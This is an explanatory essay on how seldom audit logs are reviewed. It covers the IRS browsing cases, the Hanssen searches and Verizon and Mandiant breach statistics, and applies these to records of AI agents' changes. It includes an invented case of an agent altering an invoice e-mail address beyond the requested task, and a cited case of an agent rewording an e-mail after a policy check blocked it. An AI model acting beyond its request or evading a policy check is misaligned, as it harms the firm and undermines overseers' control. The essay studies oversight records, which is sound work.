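# How rarely audit trails are read, and what that means for records of AI agents' changes

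## What an audit trail is and what counts as reviewing one

An audit trail, also called an audit log, is a time-ordered record that a computer system keeps of who or what did which action to which object. Most organisations with a network have several. The operating system keeps one of logins and shutdowns, the mail server keeps one of messages, and a payroll program may keep one of every salary change a clerk makes. The US government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published more than one definition. *An Introduction to Computer Security*, a general NIST handbook, gives the simplest, which is a series of records of computer events. Under the stricter definition in NIST's glossary, the record must be good enough for someone to reconstruct and examine the whole sequence of events around an operation, from its start to its result.

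Log review is the examination of an audit trail, by a person or a program, to find anything that needs action. People often confuse the record with the review, partly because the word "audit" can cover both. The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), written for the makers and operators of computers that handled classified information, uses "audit" for the whole process of recording, examining and reviewing activity. NIST uses "audit trail" for the record and "auditing" for a review of an organisation's controls, in which the trail is one source of information.

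AI agents have added a new kind of record. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, using other software to edit files, change database rows, alter settings and send messages. The person who set the task does not approve each step. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that working without this approval is part of what makes agents worth having, and that it makes checking depend on the permissions, records and controls around the agent.

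An agent change record shows what an agent altered during a task. A trace is broader and records every step the agent took, including searches that changed nothing, along with any text it wrote along the way. A self-report is the closing summary in which the agent tells the user what it did. The agent writes this summary itself, whereas the software around the model logs each action as it happens (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, 2026). The closest older equivalent of a change record is the audit trail used in drug manufacturing. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on good manufacturing practice, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), defines an audit trail as a secure, time-stamped electronic record from which a reader can reconstruct how someone created, modified or deleted another record.

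For decades, investigators of computer break-ins have found evidence in logs that nobody had read in time. Agents now produce records too, and the people best placed to read them often delegated the task so that they wouldn't have to watch it. Will these records also go unread? Organisations have tried to get older kinds of log read by requiring daily review, adding screens that demand a confirmation, and automating alerts. Which of these measurably improved review, and is there reason to expect the same for records of agents' changes?

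### One change, two entries

Suppose that M. Okafor, who works in the accounts department of a small firm, asks an agent to correct a customer's postal address. The agent corrects it, and also replaces the e-mail address to which the firm sends that customer's invoices. The entries below are invented, and both concern that second change. In the database's ordinary log it takes up one line:

```
2026-03-04 09:12:07 db1 user=mokafor UPDATE customers/4471 success
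```

An agent change record could hold a good deal more about the same event.

| Field | Ordinary log entry | Agent change entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 March 2026, 09:12:07 | 4 March 2026, 09:12:07 |
| Actor | mokafor | accounts agent, session 83, for mokafor |
| Request | absent | "Correct the postal address of customer 4471" |
| Action | update | update |
| Object | customer 4471 | customer 4471, invoice e-mail |
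| Before | absent | accounts@larkfield.example |
| After | absent | office@larkfield.example |
| Approval | absent | none |
| Result | success | success |
| Stated reason | absent | "Customer's letter gives this address" |

The time puts entries in order, and "db1" names the machine. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the rulebook for businesses that handle payment cards, requires companies to synchronise their clocks, because investigators otherwise struggle to work out the order of events across several machines.

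The actor field in the ordinary entry is misleading. The agent was working through Okafor's account, so the log line names Okafor, who never touched the invoice address. The National Computer Security Center long ago called for audit data detailed enough to trace an event to the individual or process that acted, or on whose behalf the action was taken, and that wording covers an agent quite well. The request field links the change to what the person asked for. Without it, a reader can't see that changing the e-mail address was outside the job.

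For sensitive applications, NIST recommends recording the action and its object in more detail, including which rows and columns a user changed and a "before" and "after" picture of the data, but cautions that such pictures can use a lot of computing resources. In Okafor's case, the firm also needs the before value to undo the change. The approval field shows whether a person agreed to this step. The result field shows whether the attempt succeeded, and failed attempts should have entries too. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a design paper on agent software, describes writing one entry before an action starts and another if it ends in an error. It also argues for recording why an agent acted as well as what it did.

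The agent wrote the reason in that last field, so it is evidence only of what the agent claimed. A reader would have to check elsewhere whether the customer's letter exists.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has two terms that help describe the difference between the two columns. An action is "covered" if it appears in the record at all, and "recoverable" if enough fields survive for someone to reconstruct it. In the ordinary line, the change to customer 4471 is covered but not recoverable.

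### From the event to a response

To respond to an event using an audit trail, an organisation must record the event, then keep, open, understand and act on the record. If any of these steps fails, the organisation is roughly where it would have been with no log, at least for stopping the damage.

Recording fails more often than the table above suggests. NIST warned that some system-level trails could not detect failed login attempts, and so could not log them, even though repeated failures are a classic sign of an intruder. Some of the changes a coding agent makes by running shell commands may also go untracked, according to work by Mirzoian cited in *Before the First Edit?* (2026). Logs can also omit whole episodes. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an e-mail, a policy check blocks it, the agent retries with different wording and a person approves the second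 version. If the log holds only the final message, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary e-mail from a successful attempt to get round the policy.

Keeping an entry means that it still exists, unaltered, when someone wants it. The PCI Security Standards Council requires twelve months of logs, with the latest three months immediately available, and protection against editing, since intruders often try to edit logs to hide their activity. Nian and colleagues grade that protection on four levels: none; a log that only allows additions; a log that links entries by cryptographic fingerprints, so that altering one breaks the links after it; and a log with digital signatures that an outsider can verify. Only two of the agent-logging approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident protection.

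Audit trails are known for going unopened, and official guidance has not always covered the step of opening them in depth. NIST's *Log Management* page describes a draft revision of the agency's main guide on logs that covers planning and places "making use of log data" outside its scope. Whether anyone opens a record depends partly on having a usable way to inspect it, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks agent developers to provide, in addition to logs, interfaces through which end users can see what an agent did on their behalf.

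A reviewer can read a record without understanding it. NIST notes that reviewers have to know what normal activity looks like before they can spot unusual activity. Someone could open Okafor's change record, see one valid e-mail address replaced by another, and move on. Different readers also need different information, so one trace rarely serves them all. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish developers, who need the detailed sequence of steps; auditors, who need permissions and policy versions; and users, who need a clear account of the consequential actions and of what they can still change.

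The last stage is action, which becomes less useful the longer it is delayed. How quickly this happens depends on what the agent changed. For example, a team can restore an earlier version of its code weeks later but cannot unsend a message.

A study may measure any one of these stages, and its result is weak evidence about the others. An investigator who finds traces of a break-in on a victim's disks has established that the system recorded and kept the events. Software that counts how often staff load the log page measures whether they open the log. A seeded test entry, a fake problem that a researcher plants in the material to see whether reviewers notice it, helps measure whether they understand what they read. Dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery, depends on all the stages, so it cannot show which one failed.

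Published material on agents describes the early stages, such as monitoring, much more often than the later ones. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers. They found clear descriptions of monitoring traces in 37, of checks by a validator independent of the agent in 4, and of ways to recover from a wrong action in 2. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and they could not see controls that companies don't publish. The imbalance is still large, and it is in the direction the older history would suggest.

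### Three things "reviewed" can mean

When an organisation reports that it reviewed a log, it may mean that an employee signed a form, a program scanned the entries, or a person read them. Rules seldom specify which. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* reproduces the current federal control on audit review for cloud services that sell to the US government. The control requires agencies to "review and analyze" audit records for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity and report what they find, but each organisation decides how often to do this and what counts as unusual. The FDA lists manufacturing regulations that require firms to have records "checked," "verified," or "reviewed," which could mean rather different amounts of attention.

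The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security standards for the payment card industry, made automated mechanisms mandatory for log review after 31 March 2025 because the volume of data makes manual review difficult even for one or two systems. To check compliance with daily review, an assessor examines written procedures, observes the process and interviews staff. A company can pass these checks without anyone learning whether its reviewers, human or software, would notice a bad entry. The Council comes closest to such a test in its guidance on penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a company's systems. There, the Council suggests that companies also consider testing whether their logging and monitoring work.

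A scan can flag far more harmless entries than real problems. Whether it does depends on the base rate, which is the share of all entries that are real problems, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless entries the scan wrongly flags. Stefan Axelsson illustrated this with a medical test, and *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) applies his example to computer commands. If 1 person in 10,000 has a disease and the test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, testing 10,000 people yields about 100 false alarms and at most one real case. Axelsson therefore argued in 2000 that detecting intrusions requires a low false-alarm rate as well as a high rate of catching real ones, an argument Erbacher revisits in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022).

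### What the record is for

Organisations keep audit trails to work out what happened after a problem, to deter misconduct, to prove compliance and to detect problems in time to act. Only detection requires routine reading, so an unread log is not always a failure.

A log kept for reconstruction can go unread for years. NIST compares this use to an insurance policy. After a crash or a theft, an administrator works back through the entries to find out how, when and why things went wrong. To serve this purpose, the entries must be complete and untampered with.

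Whether an audit trail must be read to deter misuse is less clear-cut. NIST holds that users are less likely to get round security policy if they know that the system records their actions. The National Computer Security Center was stricter, requiring that would-be offenders know both that the trail exists and that someone actively uses it to catch attempts. On that view, nobody has to read every entry every day, but users must believe that someone may read the trail. If staff learn that no one has opened the log in years, it will presumably deter them less.

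Nian and colleagues show that a log cannot establish whether anyone complied with a rule if it omits a field the rule depends on, however many entries it has. If Okafor's firm required a person's approval before any change to billing details, the ordinary log line would not show whether anyone had approved the change, but the agent change entry would show that no one had. Where the rule itself requires review, the firm must also show that a review took place, and a signature may be enough.

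Detection is different because it has a deadline. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the intent of PCI DSS requirement 10?* (2014) distinguishes using logs after a compromise to investigate what happened from reviewing them daily to find a possible compromise early and limit the exposure. In Okafor's firm the deadline is the next billing run. Someone who reads the change record that afternoon can restore the old address before any invoice goes to the wrong one, while someone who reads it in June, after the customer has complained, can only learn what happened.

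## 1980 to 2002: government systems keep audit trails that few people read

In 1980, large organisations shared one expensive computer among many users and kept records of use mainly for billing. *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultant's report by James P. Anderson Co., describes an unnamed client that also relied on those records for security. The client collected accounting data from all its machines every day, produced audit reports weekly or monthly, and then moved the raw data to tape, keeping several years' worth.

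Some of the reports went to security officers responsible for particular applications, but most went to the client's data processing staff. The people who used a database or paid for it generally received none. Programmers with direct access to the files could bypass the application's controls without leaving a trace in its log, so the main recipients belonged to the group best able to avoid being recorded.

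The audit trails also recorded the wrong information for security work. Some systems recorded how many pages of data moved between storage and the processor, but not whether the user had read or written them. That was enough for billing, but a security officer needs to know if someone has opened a program as if it were a data file, because ordinary users run programs and rarely read or rewrite them. James P. Anderson Co. considered such activity an almost certain clue to a break-in. It concluded that security audit trails were seldom complete and "almost never geared to the needs of the security officers."

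### Letting a program choose what to read

The firm proposed leaving the existing reports unchanged and adding a program that would pick out unusual activity for the security officer. The officer would first draw up a watch list, which the firm expected to hold 50 to 100 cases at a time, some chosen at random. Once a day the program would extract the listed users' records, combine them into one summary per session, and compare each summary with a stored history of the same user's sessions involving the same set of files.

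The comparison used four main measures: processor time, input and output operations, time connected, and characters sent to the terminal. For each one the program kept the mean, *m*, and the standard deviation, *s*, which describes how widely the values usually spread around the mean. It reported a session as an exception if a new value *x* was too far from the mean in either direction:

|*x* − *m*| > 2.58 *s*

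It also reported any session that involved a new combination of files or exceeded a fixed limit. The officer could then ask for a trace, which in this design was every record of the chosen session in time order.

The firm described values beyond 2.58 standard deviations as lying in the "five percent range". If the measure follows a bell curve, the correct figure is about 1%. But the program tests several measures at once, and with four independent measures, about 4% of ordinary sessions would fail at least one test. The firm expected nearly all exceptions to be harmless, and advised investigating a person by conventional means only if the exceptions kept recurring.

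In a worked example, the program counts a user's logins in each hour of two different days, squares the difference for each hour and adds up the 24 results. Five sample users scored 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41, and the firm said one would expect the users with 107 and 41 to be reported. The test isn't useful for somebody who habitually logs in at any hour, because no hour is abnormal for them.

How well profiles work depends on who is misusing the system. An outsider using a stolen password, whom the firm called a masquerader, adds to the real user's activity, and the extra activity may stand out. A user who has seized control of the machine can switch off the recording. A legitimate user who misuses their own access falls between these two. The firm thought large-scale misuse of this kind could be detected, but said that small amounts "would not be detected under any circumstance." The tax agency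 staff and the FBI agent discussed below were all legitimate users.

### The Orange Book and the duty to record

The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover, set out what a secure computer had to be able to record. A first version appeared in August 1983. The book sorted systems into classes from D, the lowest, to A1, the highest, and required auditing from class C2 upward.

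A C2 system had to be able to record logins, file openings, program starts, deletions, and the actions of operators and administrators. Each entry had to give the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. Entries about files also had to name the file. The system had to protect the trail from tampering, limit who could read it, and let an administrator select the actions of particular users.

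These requirements all apply to the product. An evaluator could test whether a computer produced a readable trail, but not whether the office that later bought it would read one. The control objective, as the National Computer Security Center quotes it, was to give authorised personnel "the ability to audit" relevant actions, with each installation selecting what to record according to its own needs. The system itself did not have to do any monitoring until the higher class B3, where it had to count suspicious events and notify the administrator as soon as they passed a threshold.

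In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, described a general model for programs that read audit trails. She started from the hypothesis that security violations show up as abnormal patterns of use in a system's audit records. Her model keeps a profile of how each subject, such as a user, normally behaves towards each object, such as a file. When a new audit record arrives, rules match it to the relevant profiles, update them, and report an anomaly if the behaviour departs too far from the past. The model works in real time, whereas the 1980 design ran once a day, and it does not depend on a particular operating system or kind of attack.

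One of her statistical tests makes the same comparison with a mean and standard deviation, and she noted that it does not require a bell curve. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of values can lie more than *d* standard deviations from the mean, whatever their distribution. The 1980 cutoff of 2.58 therefore guarantees only that no more than about 15% of values will be flagged, and a system that flagged close to that share would give reviewers a lot to read. Modern alerting systems descend from this approach and have the same problem.

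### The tax agency's browsing problem

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, tried having managers read its audit trails, and later tried using a program. Its staff looked up and adjusted taxpayers' accounts through the Integrated Data Retrieval System, which had about 56,000 users nationwide. Some users looked at the accounts of friends, relatives, neighbours and celebrities, known as browsing, and a few issued fraudulent refunds.

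*IRS Information Systems* (1993), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes who was responsible for spotting misuse at the IRS's Philadelphia service center. There, 5,034 employees had access to the system, and 340 "unit security representatives", usually the heads of their units, received weekly, monthly or quarterly reports summarising thousands of accesses. The reports highlighted a few suspicious kinds of access, such as opening a spouse's or a colleague's account, but did not identify repeated access to one taxpayer's account, browsing trends or large-dollar transactions, so a manager could have read every page and still missed most of the misuse.

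Twenty computer systems analysts at the Philadelphia center had unlimited access to its taxpayer data and programs. The center produced weekly reports on their activity, sometimes listing several hundred accesses by a single analyst. The security administrator did not pass these reports on to the analysts' supervisors, who knew what each analyst was meant to be working on that week. He told the auditors that he usually looked the reports over and then threw them away, so nobody could compare old reports with new ones to look for trends. Nobody was required to review the activity of the six security officers, who also had unlimited access.

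IRS internal auditors analysed the use of one command, which let an employee read certain information in a taxpayer's account, and identified 363 employees who had used the system for non-business purposes without management's knowledge. They referred 79 of them for investigation of possible crimes. GAO pointed out that such one-off reviews could not be relied on to catch unauthorised access routinely. The review does show that, at least for this command, the IRS's failure was mostly that it did not read its records. Other records were incomplete. Hinchman (1994), in *IRS Automation*, told the Senate that some access to tax accounts might leave no record, or one with too little detail to investigate.

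### A program that produced too many leads

In 1994 the IRS introduced the Electronic Audit Research Log (EARL), a program that searched the retrieval system's records for a few known patterns of abuse. Hinchman, a GAO official, reasoned that because managers have limited time, exception reports from such tools should give them only what they need to investigate. But in 1995 GAO found that the security reports were cumbersome and "virtually useless" to the managers responsible for computer security, and the IRS revised the program the following year.

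GAO's *IRS Systems Security* (1997) found two main faults in EARL. It covered only one retrieval system, although staff could also reach taxpayer data through others. It also did not distinguish browsing from legitimate work well enough, so it produced a great many potential incidents that someone had to check slowly by hand. The Treasury Department required the IRS to meet the Orange Book's C2 level of protection, but a C2 trail does not record why an employee opened an account, so a person had to work out whether each access had a business purpose.

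Facilities also differed in what they did after someone read a lead. Staff at one facility referred every potential violation to the IRS's internal security investigators, while staff at another sent some to labour relations instead. The share of browsing cases that ended in counselling in 1995 ranged from none at one facility to 77% at another. One facility never publicised its disciplinary outcomes, and an IRS committee found that employees did not think the agency was pursuing browsers aggressively. If an audit trail deters people only when they believe somebody uses it, as the National Computer Security Center held, these practices were poorly suited to deterring browsing.

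According to *The Internal Revenue Service*, the privacy group EPIC's collection of documents on the affair, both houses of Congress passed bills against browsing on 15 April 1997. GAO had published its findings a week earlier. The resulting law, enacted in August, made wilful unauthorised inspection of taxpayer data a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, and required the dismissal of any federal employee convicted of it.

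The ten IRS service centers had each been running their own versions of EARL and researching the results in their own way. During 1998, a single central unit staffed by data analysts, programmers and criminal investigators took over the work. GAO's *Confidentiality of Tax Data* (1999) gives the results for the 14 months to November 1998, which include the handover.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Leads received, from all sources | 5,468 |
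| of which EARL produced | 4,742 |
| Leads on which analysts finished preliminary work | 4,392 |
| Leads referred for full investigation | 338 |
| Share of EARL's closed leads referred | 5% |
| Share of other closed leads referred | about 22% |

The other leads included complaints from taxpayers and colleagues. Analysts had to work through about twenty of EARL's leads to find one worth investigating, compared with four or five of the others. But EARL produced so many leads that it supplied more than half of the referrals, and switching it off would have lost many cases. These referrals were not proven offences. Of the cases alleged to have occurred after the new law, the IRS had completed 36 by January 1999 and found deliberate unauthorised access in 15. All 15 employees resigned or lost their jobs.

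Much of the waste came from a single rule, which compared the first six letters of an employee's surname with those of the taxpayers whose records the employee had opened. The rule was presumably meant to catch people looking up relatives. It generated 3,793 leads, 69% of the total, but only 67 of the 338 referrals. In February 1999 the IRS replaced EARL with a system that required an exact match of names, which officials expected to produce fewer and better leads. GAO did not test whether it did. An exact match should reduce false alarms, but neither rule would detect an employee looking up a neighbour, or a sister who had changed her name.

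The new system still covered only the retrieval system, which, according to IRS officials, handled about 85% of accesses to taxpayer data. The rest went through an estimated 130 other systems that had no comparable program, and the IRS relied on supervisors to notice misuse there. In the longer term, it planned to modernise its computers so that employees could open only records they had a work-related reason to see, which would reduce the need to find misuse afterwards.

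### The FBI agent who searched for himself

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until the bureau arrested him in February 2001. He had legitimate access to the Automated Case Support system, the FBI's electronic case files, and used it to look for signs that colleagues suspected him. Among other things, he searched for his own name and terms such as "dead drop", a hiding place where a spy leaves material for collection.

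The system recorded these searches, and the FBI's affidavit supporting his arrest listed some of them by date and search term. By then investigators suspected him because of material from a Russian source. The searches had raised no suspicion when he made them, because the bureau did not routinely review how its staff used the system. In 2002 a commission led by William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, criticised the bureau's weak controls on access to its case files and its failure to monitor their use. The following year the Justice Department's inspector general recommended, among other measures, an audit program to detect employees who used FBI computers to find out whether they were under investigation.

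The IRS's much-criticised surname rule would probably have flagged Hanssen's searches for his own name. It would also have flagged agents who searched for their own names to find old case reports, so someone at the FBI would have had to read the results and ask each agent the reason for the search.

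## 2004 to 2012: breach investigators count the warnings left unread in logs

The IRS and FBI cases show that misuse can sit unread in an audit trail for years, but two organisations are too few to show how common this is. In 2008 Verizon, a telecommunications company that also investigated computer break-ins for paying clients, published statistics from four years of its cases. People still cite its reports as evidence that most breach victims had the warning signs in their own logs.

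### How Verizon built its dataset

Verizon's *2008 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 500 investigations from 2004 to 2007. Verizon estimates that these included about a third of the breaches that became public in 2005 and a quarter of those that did in both 2006 and 2007. Many of the other breaches investigated never became public. More than half of the victims were retailers or food and drink businesses.

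The team only began recording a standard set of details for each case in 2007. For older cases, it interviewed the investigators and used any files and notes that still existed, so much of the dataset is a reconstruction. Investigators can probably remember years later who reported a breach, but may be less reliable on whether the victim should have noticed it sooner.

Verizon's *2012 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2012) covers 855 incidents, of which Verizon's own investigators handled only 90. Police forces and other agencies in five countries, including the US Secret Service, contributed the other 765. Everyone coded their cases in a shared scheme that records who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and how. Verizon worked on more than 250 engagements that year but counted only those in which it had confirmed that someone compromised data.

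### What the percentages measure

According to Verizon's 2008 report, in 82% of cases "the victim possessed the ability to discover the breach" had it more diligently monitored and analysed the event information it already had. Event monitoring or log analysis contributed to the discovery of only 4% of breaches, while employees who noticed something odd during their ordinary work caught 12%. Outsiders alerted the victim in 75% of cases, often after someone had used the stolen data for fraud.

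In the report's recommendations, the 82% is instead the share of cases in which evidence of the events leading up to the breach was "available to the organization prior to actual compromise." This is a much stronger claim, because it means these firms had a chance to prevent the compromise, not merely to discover it, possibly after the data had gone.

Verizon's timings cast doubt on the stronger claim, that reading logs would have prevented the thefts. In 47% of cases the intruder reached the data within minutes or hours of first entry, so someone who read the previous day's log each morning would usually have been too late. The weaker claim, that reading logs would have limited the losses, is better supported. 63% of the breaches then went undiscovered for months, and intruders often left behind software that kept capturing data, so finding them after a day would have reduced what they took.

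Sources give both 86% and 87% as the share of victims in the 2010 report, which covered breaches in 2009, who had evidence of the breach in their logs. Krebs on Security (2010) quoted Bryan Sartin as saying that in 86% of the breaches the victims "could read the entire event out of their logs." SecurityWeek's *Sloppy Security Faulted in Data Breach Study* reported that 87% of victims had evidence in their log files and missed it. Sartin co-wrote the report, so 86% is the better choice. The 2008 report also contains an 87%, but that is the share of breaches that investigators thought reasonable security controls would have prevented.

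The claim's meaning changed as it spread, which matters more than the one-point difference. Krebs on Security also wrote that victims could have prevented 86% of the breaches by looking for unusual patterns in their web server logs, but Sartin was talking about working out what had happened. An investigator can use log entries to reconstruct a theft that took twenty minutes, but nobody could have read them in time to prevent it.

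The 2012 figure, 84%, is the share of cases in which log evidence was available to forensic investigators, and it covers only Verizon's own 90 cases. Log review led to the discovery of at most about 1% of all 855 breaches. At organisations with at least 1,000 employees the share was 8%, or about five of only 60 breaches.

| Report | Share | What the investigators judged | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
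| 2008 | 82% | The victim could have discovered the breach from event data it had | More than 500, from 2004 to 2007 |
| 2010 | 86% | The victim could have read the whole event in its logs | Breaches in 2009 |
| 2012 | 84% | Log evidence was available for the forensic investigation | Verizon's own 90 cases |

The three numbers measure different things, although they are close together. Only the 2008 number is about what the victim could have done.

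### Why nobody was reading

In 2008 Verizon concluded that most organisations had the technology, people and know-how they needed, but no set procedure for collecting, analysing and reporting unusual log activity. It rejected the explanations that the detection rate was low because firms had not installed monitoring tools, because the tools didn't work, or because attackers had outgrown them. Adoption had been high for some time, and ICSA Labs, a division of Verizon, had tested many of the devices and certified that they were effective.

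Two years later, Verizon (2010) gave a different explanation when it announced its new report, saying that victims often overlooked the evidence because they lacked staff, tools or processes. By 2012 it said that small businesses typically lacked both the knowledge and the technology to monitor their systems. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A schedule and someone to enforce it may be enough for a company whose trained staff never open the logs, but they would not help a restaurant where nobody can read a log.

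Verizon (2011) described a breached company that had recently bought a security information and event management system, which gathers logs from many machines and raises alerts. The company had then let the system's administrator go to save money. When the investigators arrived, the system was full of alerts pointing to the breach. According to the same report, discovery through log analysis and review had "dwindled down to 0%."

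In a passage quoted by Krebs on Security, the 2010 report also described firms that were determined to install a particular software patch by the end of the week but had not looked at their log files in months. Investigators confirmed no intrusions that year through a flaw that a patch would have fixed. Sartin thought that many firms made the problem worse by buying more devices, because each one produced more logs that nobody looked at properly. Verizon sold security services, so it had an interest in making the problem look large, but telling customers to look at what they already owned was not an obvious sales pitch.

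In 2012 Verizon wrote that its investigators commonly heard from employees who had noticed something strange on a system but told nobody, usually because they didn't know what to do or didn't think it was important.

### Looking at the haystack

Sartin disagreed with firms that compared finding a break-in in their logs to finding a needle in a haystack. He suggested scrolling very fast through a web server's log, even one of 500 gigabytes. A web server records every request it receives, and nearly all of them look alike, so the screen shows the same pattern over and over. Then, he said, a request appears that is 33 lines long instead of three, and the server sends back error codes.

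Entries like this are typical of SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form or address to try to get the site to pass them to its database. The commands make the request unusually long. Failed attempts tend to produce error messages, and attackers often fail many times before they succeed.

In 2012 Verizon described a more systematic version, in which an investigator compares whole haystacks and looks for the one that differs. The steps are simple:

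1. Reduce each day's log to a single number, such as its size, its number of lines or the length of its lines.
2. Plot the numbers over time.
3. Open only the logs from the days that stand out.

Line length is particularly good at exposing SQL injection in web addresses. Verizon also suggested tracking the number of e-mails sent and received, the amount of each type of traffic and the countries connections come from. A few commands on an ordinary Linux or Windows machine can produce most of these numbers.

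Verizon illustrated the method with two charts. One plotted the size of a log file through 2010 and showed an obvious anomaly. The other plotted logins and logouts on a remote access system between 2009 and 2011. It was spiky throughout, except for a gap in the entries that helped investigators date the breach. A fall in activity may mean that an intruder has deleted entries or turned off logging, so it deserves as much attention as a spike. In about a third of its own cases, Verizon found signs that the intruder had tried to erase, hide or corrupt evidence.

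This resembles the 1980 design by James P. Anderson Co., except that Verizon's investigators summarised a whole system's log instead of comparing each user with their own history. Their method takes much less work, but it will miss an intruder whose activity is small compared with everyone else's.

The investigators also had an advantage over the victims, which Verizon acknowledged by calling the anomalies obvious "with glorious 20/20 hindsight". An investigator already knows that a break-in happened, and often roughly when. Suppose that a firm tracks 20 of these daily numbers, and that each looks unusual on 1% of days for harmless reasons, such as a sale, a failed backup or a search engine indexing the site. The firm's administrator will have to explain about 73 unusual readings a year. An investigator who knows that the thieves took the data in March has about six to check, and expects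 the attack to have caused at least one of them.

A Krebs on Security reader who used fast scrolling, mostly on logs unrelated to security, commented under the article that it worked well but was subjective. He had found that members of an administration team varied greatly in their ability to spot a change. He preferred scripts, written for each organisation, that hide the normal entries and leave the rest for a person to investigate.

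Like the administrator, a person who opens an agent's change record usually hasn't been told that one of the changes is wrong and has no date to work back from.

### Would reading the logs have caught the breaches?

Reading logs would not necessarily catch 84% of breaches just because 84% had log evidence. One reason is that the dataset includes only firms that lost data. If a firm reads its logs, spots an intruder and removes him before he takes anything, the case doesn't qualify, even if Verizon worked on it.

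An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 intrusions, 200 of them at firms that read their logs. Reading logs lets these firms stop 150 intrusions before any data leave. The other 50 become breaches, and the firms later discover 30 of them by reading logs. All 800 intrusions at the other firms become breaches. An investigator who counts breaches would find 850, of which firms had discovered 30, or about 3.5%, through log review. That is close to Verizon's 2008 figure, even though log review prevented three-quarters of the breaches at the firms that used it.

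Nobody knows whether the real numbers are anything like this. But researchers can't tell from either the 4% or the 82% how well log review works. To find out whether unread logs contribute to breaches, they would have to compare the victims with similar firms that had no breach. If those firms didn't read their logs either, the neglect may have made little difference.

The sample also omits breaches that nobody has discovered. Banks found many of these thefts by checking whether customers whose cards were used for fraud had all shopped at the same place. That works for payment cards, and 84% of the cases in the 2008 report involved some card data, but it doesn't work for stolen designs or e-mails. Verizon believed that losses of other kinds of data were far worse than its numbers indicated, because no similar mechanism exists to detect them. Some of those victims presumably still have evidence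 in their logs, and counting them would further lower the share of breaches discovered by log review.

At least 612 of the 855 victims in the 2012 figures had 100 employees or fewer, and more than half were in the accommodation and food trade, mostly restaurants. The share of breaches that outsiders discovered had risen from 61% in 2009 to 86% in 2010 and 92% in 2011. In 2011 Verizon doubted that the size of the victims explained the rise, but a year later it said the mix of victims was the main reason and that the role of its police partners also mattered. Police forces supplied most of the cases, so it isn't surprising that they told most of the victims about the breaches. The finding that log review discovered about 1% of breaches therefore applies mainly to restaurants and shops. Few of them had anyone to read logs, and among the card-handling victims whose compliance Verizon reviewed,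 11% met the card industry's rule on tracking and monitoring access.

A log entry can also record a break-in without being recognisable as one. In 42% of the cases in the 2008 report, the intruder came in through software for controlling a computer remotely, and in many of these he used an account that the victim had set up for a supplier. The log would show the supplier's account logging in, as it did every week. A shop's manager would take this for a normal visit unless he knew, as an investigator might, that the supplier wasn't working that night. SQL injection leaves much more obvious traces, so Sartin's claim that victims could have seen the attack simply by looking is more plausible in those cases.

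Verizon's percentages come from investigators who already knew a breach had occurred. The percentages are good evidence that organisations recorded and kept the traces of most breaches and that log review seldom uncovered them, but poor evidence of how many breaches a diligent reader would have caught. Researchers could measure that directly by giving administrators a mixture of logs, some from firms just before a breach was discovered and others from firms without one, and counting the breaches they found and the false alarms they raised.

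### Mandiant's figures for 2025

More recent figures come from *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of the incident-response company Mandiant. In 52% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim's own organisation was the first to detect malicious activity, up from 43% in 2024 (Kutscher, 2026). The median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14.

Organisations found more of the intrusions themselves, yet the typical intruder stayed longer. Kutscher thought the longer stays were probably due to attackers becoming better at evading defences. They also show that organisations that discover an intrusion themselves do not necessarily discover it quickly.

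Mandiant's 52% and Verizon's 4% and 1% measure different things. Verizon's figures cover discoveries through log review, while Mandiant's covers every kind of internal discovery, which would include an alert from security software or an employee who noticed something odd. The closest Verizon equivalent is its 2012 total for internal discovery, which combines monitoring with employees' observations.

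That total was 6% for all the victims and 44% for those with at least 1,000 employees. Internal detection has improved almost ninefold since 2011 compared with the 6%, but it has hardly changed compared with the 44%, and Mandiant's 2024 figure was slightly below 44%. The 44% is probably the better comparison, because high technology and finance were the most common industries among the organisations that hire Mandiant, which makes them more like Verizon's large companies than its restaurants. They are not the same firms, however.

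Verizon and Mandiant also count different cases: Verizon counted confirmed losses of data, while Mandiant counts intrusions, including ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. An attacker who wants a ransom must eventually reveal the attack, which shortens dwell time whether or not anyone reads a log. Verizon sorted its timings into hours, days, weeks and months, while Mandiant gives a median number of days. A chart running from Verizon's months to Mandiant's 14 days would show a large improvement, but nobody could say how much of it came from better detection and how much from different victims and crimes.

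Mandiant's figures also indicate how much time there is to read the logs. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group, which carries out the main attack. According to Kutscher, the median time between the break-in and the handover was more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. He advised security teams to treat minor alerts as signs that a second group is about to act. Reading the logs daily is too slow to prevent a handover that happens within 22 seconds, but it may still limit what the second group does afterwards.

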